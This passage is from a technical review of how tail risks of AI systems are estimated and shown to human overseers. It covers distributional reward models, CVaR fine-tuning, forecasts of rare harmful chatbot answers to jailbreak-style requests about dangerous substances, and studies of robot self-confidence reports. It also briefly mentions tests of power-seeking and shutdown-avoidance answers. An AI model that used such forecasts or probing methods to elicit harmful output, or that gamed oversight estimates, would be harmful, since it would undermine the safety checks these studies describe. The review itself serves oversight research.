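| What the overseer gets | A CVaR, possibly beyond any observed loss | A range for one return, correct on average over states | A CVaR for the whole task |

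A company with only driving records can't use Tail-Influence Sampling, because the method requires restarting the system from a given state, and a real car can't be returned to the moment before a skid. The company could instead calibrate intervals on held-out trips, and extrapolate if it had reason to think that severe losses develop from moderate ones. A company with a good simulator has less reason to accept either compromise, but the simulator must still include the hazard, and the system must behave the same way after a restart as it would if it had reached that state without one.

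Developers could also combine two methods, using targeted sampling to estimate how often the delivery robot crashes and a Pareto curve to estimate how large the resulting losses are. The curve may well suit the second task because minor and severe crashes have similar causes. None of these papers tries that combination, and it would still need some crashes to start from. If no run has ever produced one, the overseer has only the upper bound on crash frequency that the crash-free runs allow and an engineer's estimate of the worst possible loss.

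## Experiments on language models

Bourigault and colleagues reduced a language model's task to 73 fixed prompts, but few real uses can be reduced this way. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting for defining a language model's return. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward arrives once, when the answer is complete. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Adding a given token always produces the same new text, so the randomness in outcomes comes from how the model picks tokens. An agent that browses websites or runs code also faces randomness from outside the model.

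Training usually subtracts a penalty from the return when the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the new model is e²⁰ times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer. If the reward model scores that answer at 1, its return is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. A network that predicts such returns would indicate a bad outcome even though nobody objects to the answer.

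### Three distributions that are easily confused

Suppose a chatbot gives varying answers to the same question about a drug dose. Its answer is good 98% of the time, scoring 1, and dangerous 2% of the time, scoring −9. The mean score is 0.8, and the 5% CVaR is (0.02 × (−9) + 0.03 × 1) / 0.05 = −3. These scores form a return distribution in the sense used so far.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If leaving it out is worth 1 to the 80% of users who don't need it and −10 to the 20% who do, the mean is −1.2 and the 5% CVaR is −10. The answer is the same every time, so the spread comes from users' different opinions of it. A reward model trained on comparisons would favour leaving the grant out despite the negative mean, because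 80% of users prefer that.

**Failures over many prompts.** Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer half the time, and the others never do. A million prompts will produce about 50 harmful answers. But a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and the return distribution for an ordinary prompt shows no risk.

An overseer who sees only "5% CVaR: −10" can't tell whether the chatbot sometimes gives a bad dose, users disagree, or some prompts are dangerous. Asking the chatbot to try again may fix a bad dose, but it won't settle a disagreement between users. If the problem is dangerous prompts, someone has to find them.

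### Predicting disagreement among raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model predicts that a rater will prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version puts probabilities on a fixed list of scores, much like C51.

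Both reward models were trained on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward models received no label for which instruction the raters had followed. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

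| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

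Compared with the ordinary model trained on all the data, ranking by the 1% quantile cut the error rate by almost half with fixed scores but only by about a fifth with the bell curve, with a small loss in helpfulness. This is a good result for spotting conflict between two goals, but it isn't evidence about rare opinions, because the conflict ran through the whole dataset, half of which came from raters judging harmlessness. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

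The scores have no natural unit either. If 90% of raters prefer one answer to another, then under the bell-curve model the gap between the means must be 1.28 times the combined standard deviation. A gap of 1.28 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits the data as well as a gap of 128 with a combined standard deviation of 100. The 1% quantile can therefore rank answers, but an overseer can't tell from it how much harm an answer might do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone, however many there are, aren't always enough to recover even the ranking of answers by average benefit.

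Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids part of this problem by training on numerical ratings. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, the model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. A second network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt, and the final quantiles are weighted averages of the attributes' quantiles.

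This averaging assumes that the harshest raters on one attribute are also the harshest on the others. Suppose two attributes count equally, and 10% of raters give each one a 0 while the rest give it a 1. The averaged quantiles put a 10% probability on a final score of 0, which is correct if the same people dislike both attributes. If nobody dislikes both, 20% of raters have a final score of 0.5 and none have a 0. The error at least makes the CVaR look worse than it is, rather than better.

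Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, against 90.8 for a similar model without distributions. It did slightly worse on the safety questions, scoring 91.1 against 92.2. The test uses only the mean of each distribution, so these scores are weak evidence about the tail.

Dorka then trained two chatbots, one to maximise the mean score and one to maximise an exponential utility that emphasises low scores. The second chatbot had higher quantiles between 5% and 25% and a similar mean. The same reward model trained the chatbots and supplied these quantiles, so the result shows that training worked as intended but doesn't show whether people found fewer answers terrible. An objection shared by 3% of people would also fall below the lowest quantile. Dorka did not train on several conflicting ratings of the same answer, leaving that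 to future work, so the predicted spread may partly reflect differences between answers that the network could not distinguish.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model turns random noise into samples of the score, so it can represent several camps of opinion. They report that its distributions develop more peaks as human disagreement grows. This is the right kind of check, but the number of peaks doesn't show whether the model assigns the right probability to a small, strongly opposed minority.

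One of the researchers' two models learned only from comparisons between answers, so they had to make up the scores. They set the target at 0.5 for every preferred answer and −0.5 for every rejected one, whether the rejected answer was dull or dangerous. Like reward clipping in Atari, this discards information about severity before learning starts.

### Training against the worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to training the language model itself. Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, which had to complete movie reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxic language. In each training round, the model generates a batch of completions. It learns from the whole batch in early rounds, so that it first sees enough good examples, and only from the completions with the lowest returns in later rounds.

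The table gives average scores on difficult prompts, where higher is better, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The improvement on the toxicity tasks is clear. The improvement on movie reviews is larger but less certain, because it is about twice its standard error and comes from only three runs. A larger model, GPT-J, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

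However, none of these figures is a CVaR of the model's answers. Chaudhary and colleagues selected difficult prompts by the prompts' own scores (at most −2.5 for movie reviews) and then averaged the scores of the completions, so a model could do well on this measure and still occasionally produce a very bad completion. The tail levels they compared for movie reviews, between 20% and 40%, also cover outcomes that are far from rare. The method trains an ordinary value network, so it produces no return distribution that an overseer could inspect.

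Their training method pools the completions from all prompts before picking the worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) states the objective differently, as the CVaR of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hostile and their answers always score −2, while answers to the rest always score 2. The pooled 50% CVaR is −2, but the average of the separate CVaRs is 0. Averaging over prompts can also hide extremely bad results on a rare prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 has a CVaR of −1,000 and all the others have a CVaR of 1, the average is about 0.9.

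A method called "risk-sensitive" isn't necessarily cautious either. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) weights rewards exponentially to help models explore. With a positive risk parameter, unusually good answers count for more. If one of eight attempts at a maths problem succeeds, ordinary training gives that attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, while the exponential version with a parameter of 2 gives it 1.55. This may well help a model learn hard problems, but it isn't meant to protect people from the worst answers.

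### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished answer

An overseer who wants a warning before an answer is complete needs a value model, which predicts the return from the text so far. Many language models are trained without one because, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), accurate value models are difficult and expensive to train at this scale. For those language models, someone would have to train a return predictor specially for the overseer.

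Several recent methods learn distributions. *Q♯* (2025) learns the distribution of the final reward when a fixed reference model finishes the answer, then uses it to steer text generation. In its maths experiments, a value model with 1 billion parameters guided a language model with 70 billion. The theory guarantees convergence only for a fixed policy, and the reference model meets this condition. But the learned distribution describes the reference model without steering, so an overseer of the steered system would see the risk of a different policy.

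*DVPO* (2025) trains several quantile predictors and averages their outputs to reduce noise, and *DFPO* (2026) passes differences between quantiles back from token to token. Both use the distributions to improve training. In a report to an overseer, the averaging in *DVPO* could mislead. If four predictors put the lowest quantile at 1 (success) and a fifth puts it at 0 (failure), the average is 0.8, which no run can return.

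In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) have a language model finish a partial solution to a maths problem several times and record the share of correct results. Their network predicts quantiles of that share. A 10% quantile of 0.6 means that the success probability is 90% likely to be at least 0.6. These quantiles look similar to those of a return distribution, but they mostly describe model uncertainty about a single probability. The worst 10% of actual outcomes may still all be wrong answers. Some of the spread is also sampling noise. With eight completions and a true success probability of 75%, the recorded share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

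Their work is a response to networks that score solutions step by step and often overestimate the chance of success. The error matters because some systems use that chance $p$ to decide how many attempts to make. To get at least one correct answer with confidence $C$, they need

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. If the network reports 50% when the truth is 20%, the system makes 7 attempts for a target of 99%, and its real chance of a correct answer is 79%. Ma and colleagues found that their correction substantially improved calibration when the original scores already ranked solutions reliably. It could not be expected to rescue scores that rank them badly, which resembles Prasad's experience with recalibration in games.

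### Estimating rare failures directly

Other researchers skip the value model and estimate how often a specified failure will happen over many prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies tiny models with one, two or four layers. The "failure" is harmless and occurs when a model given random input of a certain kind, such as Python code, ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. The researchers chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to expect even one example from random sampling. To measure the true frequencies, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type, although even then a one-in-a-billion event would turn up only about four times.

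Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a language model produces a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for sampling those inputs more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal activations and uses it to calculate how often the token would appear, without having to find an example. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate.

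The ranking of methods depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton use the penalty $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, which seems sensible for safety. But the penalty for an estimate of zero would be infinite, and importance sampling often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton rescaled every method's estimates. They chose the scale using the true probabilities, which an overseer would not have.

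Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a score that stays finite at zero, so they could drop the rescaling. They also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If 10% of the remaining cases pass each of six successive thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million, and each 10% is easy to measure. On the same benchmark, their method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. An overseer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the extrapolation method, but its overestimates could cause too many false alarms for an overseer who has to investigate each one.

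A single token is very different from a harmful action. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives harmful answers when the same prompt is repeated. This is closer to the drug-dose example, and the method used far fewer samples than simply repeating the prompt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-sized chatbots and accounted for variation both between answers to the same prompt and between prompts. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that never produced a harmful answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. They then used extreme value theory to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

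The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values, which makes the forecast sensitive to a few prompts. In the example above, if the probability for the worst prompt in 1,000 were three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 would be about six times as high.

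The main experiments covered requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The simpler alternative fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities from all the prompts.

| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Forecast for | Mean error, powers of ten | Simpler method |
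|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 100–1,000 | Shares too small to appear in the test | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method is therefore usually useful but occasionally very wrong, and there is no way to tell which from a single forecast. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared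 with 72% for the simpler method, so most errors were on the cautious side.

Two smaller experiments came closer to real use. One sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. The other varied the instructions given to a chatbot and asked it multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were off by an average of only 0.06 powers of ten, but choosing an option on a test is quite different from acting on it.

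All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and users find new uses. The forecasts also stopped at 500,000 prompts, whereas a popular chatbot handles billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect their trend lines to hold at that scale but have not tested this.

### Long agent tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps, and this is the setting where an overseer would have the most time to intervene. But the reward is often too coarse for estimating tail risk. In the long tasks that *TRCA* (2026) describes, a run returns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, so the probability of success determines the whole return distribution. An agent that completes the task but deletes someone's files along the way still gets a 1.

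Even ordinary predictions of success seem to be least accurate early in a task, when they would be most useful. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested standard value networks on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The further a decision was from the end of the task, the less of the variation in returns the networks explained. When ranking two possible actions far from the end, they did little better than chance. Their errors fell at first but grew again later in training. These networks predicted only the mean return, and there is no obvious reason to expect predictions of the tails to be better when they are learned from the same sparse reward.

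None of these studies appears to have shown its estimates to overseers or compared a learned return distribution with the outcomes of long agent tasks. To make that comparison, researchers could freeze an agent, save its state at several points in a task, and let it finish the task 100 times from each. The measured success rate at each point would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a badly wrong prediction. Checking the predicted probability of a harm that happens once in 1,000 runs would take thousands of completions from each point. The task would also have to run in a simulation that can restart from a saved point.

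## Experiments with people

Even an accurate tail estimate is of little use if the overseer misreads it or doesn't act on it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) came close to testing this. In the experiment, 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a mostly dark grid map. The robot could drive itself, but the participant could take over the steering or abort the mission at any time. Hitting a crater ended the task in failure, and debris knocked a self-driving robot into a neighbouring square. The reward was −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a crater.

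For each map, the researchers simulated the robot's policy 100 times and reduced the returns to one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". Participants read a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", but never saw the distribution. The experiment therefore shows how people use a very short summary of returns. Because those returns came from simulation rather than a neural network, the summary avoided most of the errors that affect learned distributions.

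### How the returns became a grade

The grade comes from a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which rates a system's competence on five factors, such as the quality of its model and its past experience. The factor used here compares the returns above a threshold $z^*$ with the returns below it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give a formula that, in its simplest form, amounts to

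$$I = \frac{U - D}{U + D}, \qquad U = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z - z^*, 0)], \quad D = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - Z, 0)]$$

Here $U$ is the average amount by which returns exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero, and $D$ is the average shortfall. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0 and called a score of at least 0.75 "very good", below −0.25 "bad" and below −0.75 "very bad".

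The 2022 paper gives a different formula, which cannot be right. It divides the part of the mean that comes from positive returns by the part that comes from negative returns, so the ratio is never above zero. The next step, $2/(1+e^{\text{ratio}}) - 1$, always gives a score between 0 and 1, so no robot could get a "bad" or "very bad" grade. But the results include informed reports with both grades, so the software presumably used another formula.

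Even the later formula is a weak guide to rare disasters. Policy B returns 11 with probability 99% and −89 otherwise, so $U$ is 10.89, $D$ is 0.89, and the score is 0.85. Policy A always returns 10 and scores 1. Both policies are graded "very good". The loss in Policy B's disaster would have to exceed about 1,800 before its grade fell to "bad".

The robot's own task has the same problem. Suppose the robot either reaches the goal in 30 moves, for a return of 70, or ends up in a crater after 15 moves, for a return of −115. It could then fail up to 8% of the time and still keep the grade "very good".

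Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately good score can come from likely small gains combined with very unlikely large losses. They suggest varying the threshold, or raising the gains and losses to a higher power before averaging them. Either change would separate the two policies:

| Version of the score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 1.00 (very good) | 0.85 (very good) |
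| Threshold 9 | 1.00 (very good) | 0.34 (good) |
| Threshold 0, gains and losses squared | 1.00 (very good) | 0.20 (fair) |

They prefer the unsquared version because the average gain and loss are easier to understand, but that matters less when the overseer sees only the word "fair".

### Fewer failures, but no clear rise in trust

Some participants got informed reports, computed from the simulations, and others got reports with random grades. Everyone also did a set of tasks without reports. Separately, some robots followed their policy and others moved at random half the time. Participants didn't know which kind of report or robot they had.

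Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none (p < 0.0001). The paper reports an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, but its test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies only about 0.15. The test also treats every task as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Participants with reports aborted more missions, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions rather than successes.

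Self-reported trust rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). This is not necessarily bad for an overseer, since a good report should raise trust in some robots and lower it in others, which can leave the average unchanged.

Participants did more of the driving themselves when the grade was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Participants saw only about four reports each, which gave them little chance to find out that some were random, but an overseer of a new system is in the same position. Overseers who followed reports from the networks in Prasad's audit in this way would act on many false alarms.

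Some of the "informed" reports may have been wrong too. According to the paper's description, the simulations always used the robot's proper policy, even for robots that moved at random half the time. In those cases, the grade was based on a robot that drove better than the one on the map.

The payment scheme also limits what the experiment can show about rare disasters. Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Someone who drove 30 squares by hand kept 2 points, so taking over for the whole trip was worthwhile only if the robot's chance of failure was above 60%. Short takeovers near a crater used fewer points, but the task still mostly rewarded people for responding to likely failures rather than the unlikely ones that a tail report describes.

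### When the estimate triggers a call for help

A grade that the overseer reads before the robot starts can soon be out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, from the same group, describes a physical robot that updates its grade while driving. The robot compares each observation with its model's prediction and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. If the index falls below 0.05, the robot runs new simulations and reports a new grade.

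The researchers demonstrated this ten times with a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal within 100 seconds. Each time, they blocked its way with a cardboard box that it couldn't get around by itself. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, after which the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip without another takeover. However, the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what would happen, and there were no trips without the alarm for comparison. The demonstration therefore shows that the system works, but not how much it helps a supervisor.

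False triggers are likely. Even if the model is exactly right and observations vary continuously, the surprise index falls below 0.05 on 5% of checks. The robot uses the lowest index among several measurements, which raises the rate to about 14% for three independent ones. At one check a second, a 100-second trip would have about 14 unnecessary reassessments. These needn't lead to a takeover, but each one gives the supervisor a new grade to read. The trigger also doesn't fire for dangers that the model predicts, because the observations then match its predictions.

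In 2023, Singi, He and colleagues proposed basing the call on the return distribution itself, with the robot asking an expert for help when the variance of its predicted return is high. They tested the idea on simulated navigation tasks with a limited number of calls. Variance is easy to learn, but it is an odd measure of the need for help. If a crash is certain, the variance is zero and the robot doesn't call. If the return is 0 or 20 with equal probability, the variance is 100, slightly more than Policy B's 99, so the robot would call about that before it called about Policy B's possible disaster. A trigger based on the lower tail would avoid both mistakes.

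Whether a correct trigger is worth having depends on the number of calls. Suppose the delivery robot from the theory sections calls at every blocked road. Blocked roads come up on 10% of trips, and without help one attempt in ten ends in a crash, so the overseer answers ten calls for each crash prevented. If the overseer gets a return of −5 where the robot averages −10, each call improves the return by 5 on average. A call that costs more than that in staff time isn't worth making, unless the company cares more about the tail than about the mean.

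### Ways of drawing a distribution

The simplest display that shows more than a grade is an interval that contains, say, 95% of the outcomes. A density plot is a curve that is higher where outcomes are more likely. A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with a small number of dots that each represent the same probability, so people can count dots instead of judging areas. Hypothetical outcome plots are animated and show one possible outcome after another.

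Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, compared ten displays by asking 408 people to decide when to leave for a bus, given a prediction of its arrival time. Participants made up to 40 decisions, saw the outcome of each one, and earned a bonus that depended on the results.

By the end of the experiment, people with 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff. That was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time achieved (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Decisions made with the dot plots were also more consistent. People with cumulative probability plots did nearly as well, although earlier work had suggested that the public finds such plots confusing.

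How well text displays worked depended heavily on the probability they quoted. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 99% chance of arriving led to about the same average payoff as a 20-dot plot, but payoffs varied more. A sentence based on an 85% chance was hardly better than no uncertainty information. Reporting a single tail level could therefore help overseers very little if the level is poorly chosen.

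The payoffs help explain why detail in the tail was useful. In one scenario, leaving a minute later gained 22 coins, while missing the bus cost roughly 840, because the next one came half an hour later. If arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the best choice carries about a 4% chance of missing the bus. That is two dots on a 50-dot plot but less than one on a 20-dot plot.

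*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) notes, however, that every arrival distribution in the experiment had a different mean, so a perfectly rational person who knew all the distributions could have identified the right one from its mean. In that sense, the better displays made the information easier to use but didn't add any. Policies A and B have the same mean, so an overseer would also need information beyond the mean to tell them apart.

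Dotplots also need an introduction. In the first pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with them and found them fuzzier than density plots. After an explanation, participants in a second pilot found them more concrete.

Intervals also need clear labels. The review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites a finding that intervals for an estimated average can mislead people more than intervals for individual outcomes. An overseer who reads "5% CVaR between −14 and −6" could easily mistake −14 for the worst outcome, when the interval shows uncertainty about the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

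### What happens to a 1% disaster

Most of these displays fail for Policy B, even when the distribution behind them is correct.

| Display | What an overseer of Policy B would see |
|---|---|
| 95% interval | A single point at 11 |
| Density plot, 100 pixels high | A bump about 1 pixel high at −89 |
| 20 dots | All 20 dots at 11 |
| 50 dots | One dot at −89, which suggests a 2% chance |
| 100 dots | One dot at −89 |
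| 20 randomly drawn outcomes, animated | No disaster in 82% of viewings |

Each dot in a 20-dot plot stands for 5% of the outcomes, so a 1% disaster is only a fifth of a dot. The lowest dot is at the 2.5% quantile, which for Policy B is 11. A 50-dot plot only just includes the disaster, because its lowest dot is at exactly the 1% quantile. A display can therefore omit a rare disaster, as QR-DQN's quantiles can, even if the network has learned it correctly.

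Adding dots only partly solves the problem. Showing a 1-in-1,000 disaster takes at least 500 dots, and Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work in which large numbers of dots on a small screen cancelled the advantage over density plots. Another option is to draw the worst 5% of outcomes as a separate 20-dot plot. Policy B's would have four dots at −89 and 16 at 11. This makes the danger hard to miss, but a hurried overseer might read it as a 20% chance of disaster, so the plot would need a label such as "the worst 1 in 20 runs". For a single disaster of known size, it may be best to use a sentence such as "1 run in 100 ends in a loss of 89."

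### Judging a risk and acting on it

A display that helps people estimate a probability may not help them make a decision. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) gave 622 people charts of the points a fantasy sports team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player.

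With no mean marked on the chart, the average error in the estimates was 8.6 percentage points for dotplots, 12.4 for densities, 14.0 for animated outcomes and 14.8 for intervals. Dotplots did not have the same advantage in the decisions. When the distributions were narrow compared with the chart, people made the least biased decisions using densities without a marked mean or dotplots with one. When the distributions were wide, densities and intervals without marked means did best, although people bought the player too readily with every display. Marking the mean made decisions slightly worse in most cases.

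The participants' explanations suggest a reason. Of the 442 who described their method clearly enough to classify, 62% compared how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention their spread. Only 8% said they had taken the spread into account. Few of those who watched the animation used it in the best way, which was to count how often one team beat the other.

An overseer who compared Policies A and B by distance would prefer B, because its main peak is one point ahead. Answering Kale and colleagues' question correctly would also favor B, because B does better than A 99% of the time. Anyone who tests a tail display has to ask how bad the bad outcomes are, as well as which option usually does better.

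*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) separated the two tasks more carefully. Everyone saw the same five options, each with a cost, a possible profit and a chart of its probability of success. One group answered "What is the best option?" and the other "What do you choose?" The first experiment, with 300 people, found no clear difference between the groups. The second, with 301 people and harder choices, suggested that those who chose for themselves did better, partly because they were less inclined to do nothing.

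An earlier study about choosing a house found the opposite, and Oral and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Their practical advice is still sound. Researchers who want to know whether a display improves decisions should ask people to make decisions. Overseers, for example, should be asked to approve a policy, stop it or take over, with something at stake.

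Neither study tested rare events. Success probabilities ranged from 25% to 90% in Oral and colleagues' experiments. In Kale and colleagues' study, the correct estimates ranged from 55% to 95%, excluding attention checks.

### Rare events on paper and in experience

Psychologists have studied how people respond to rare events for decades, mostly with simple gambles. Israelsen and colleagues draw on cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, care more about losses than gains, and give too much weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. An overseer who reads an accurate description of Policy B might therefore be too cautious.

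Experience tends to have the opposite effect. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learned about gambles by trying them out chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight. One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. Even over 40 decisions, as in the bus study, 67% of participants would never see an event that had a 1% chance of occurring on each decision.

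Overseers get both kinds of information, since they read the report and watch the system. At first they have only the report, but after months without an accident they may start to discount it, even though Policy B is as dangerous as before. None of the display experiments above lasted long enough to show whether this happens. It might help to put the record next to the warning: "There have been no disasters in 50 runs. With a 1% risk per run, this would happen 61% of the time."

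### Uncertainty alongside AI advice

An overseer often has to decide whether to accept a system's recommendation. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty information helps people make this kind of decision. Participants read a description of a person and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty.

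Among 445 people, seeing the AI system's prediction alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Adding the uncertainty estimate improved accuracy slightly more, though the gain only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty estimate were more accurate than the AI system, and nearly all the others would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

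A second experiment with 600 people compared a single probability with a distribution of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as dots. The researchers expected the distribution to help, but found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the displays. This is the most discouraging result for the idea that overseers benefit from seeing a whole distribution. But the task was a choice between two answers, for which a single probability is usually enough, so the result doesn't show that the shape of a distribution is useless when outcomes differ greatly in severity.

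The uncertainty estimates were also better than most systems could provide. Marusich and colleagues produced them by making small random changes to each case, and used the correct answers to ensure they were well calibrated. They say that using their method would be reckless without those answers, which a working system doesn't have. The experiment shows that people can benefit from good estimates, but an overseer with poor estimates might do worse than one with none.

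### Showing people a learned risk estimate

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) showed people values that a network had learned. The method draws a policy as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action. It labels each node with two figures, the expected future reward and the expected future cost of safety violations. Study participants answered questions about the behavior of safe and vulnerable policies under attack.

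People understood these graphs about as well as an earlier version without the two figures, and better than explanations of single decisions. The learned risk value therefore seems to have added little to their understanding, although the researchers report that it helped find and fix weaknesses in a policy. The estimated risks were off by up to about a third.

Both figures are averages, so they can't describe a tail. No participant in these experiments saw a learned return distribution and answered questions about its worst outcomes.

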